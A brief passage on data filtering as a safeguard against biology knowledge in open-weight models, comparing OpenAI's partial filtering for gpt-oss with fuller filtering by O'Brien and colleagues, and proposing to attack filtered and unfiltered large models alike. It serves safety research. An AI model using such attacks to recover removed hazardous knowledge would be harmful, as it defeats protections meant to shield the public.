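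OpenAI tried to limit gpt-oss's knowledge of biology by filtering its training data and failed, which is a reason not to rely on these results yet. OpenAI removed only part of the relevant data, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it, and this may explain the difference. Their models were also small, had no training as assistants and were weaker than other open models of the same size. Size may be part of the explanation, because a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology that remains. Testing this would mean training a much larger model twice, with and without the filter, and attacking both with the same data and tools.
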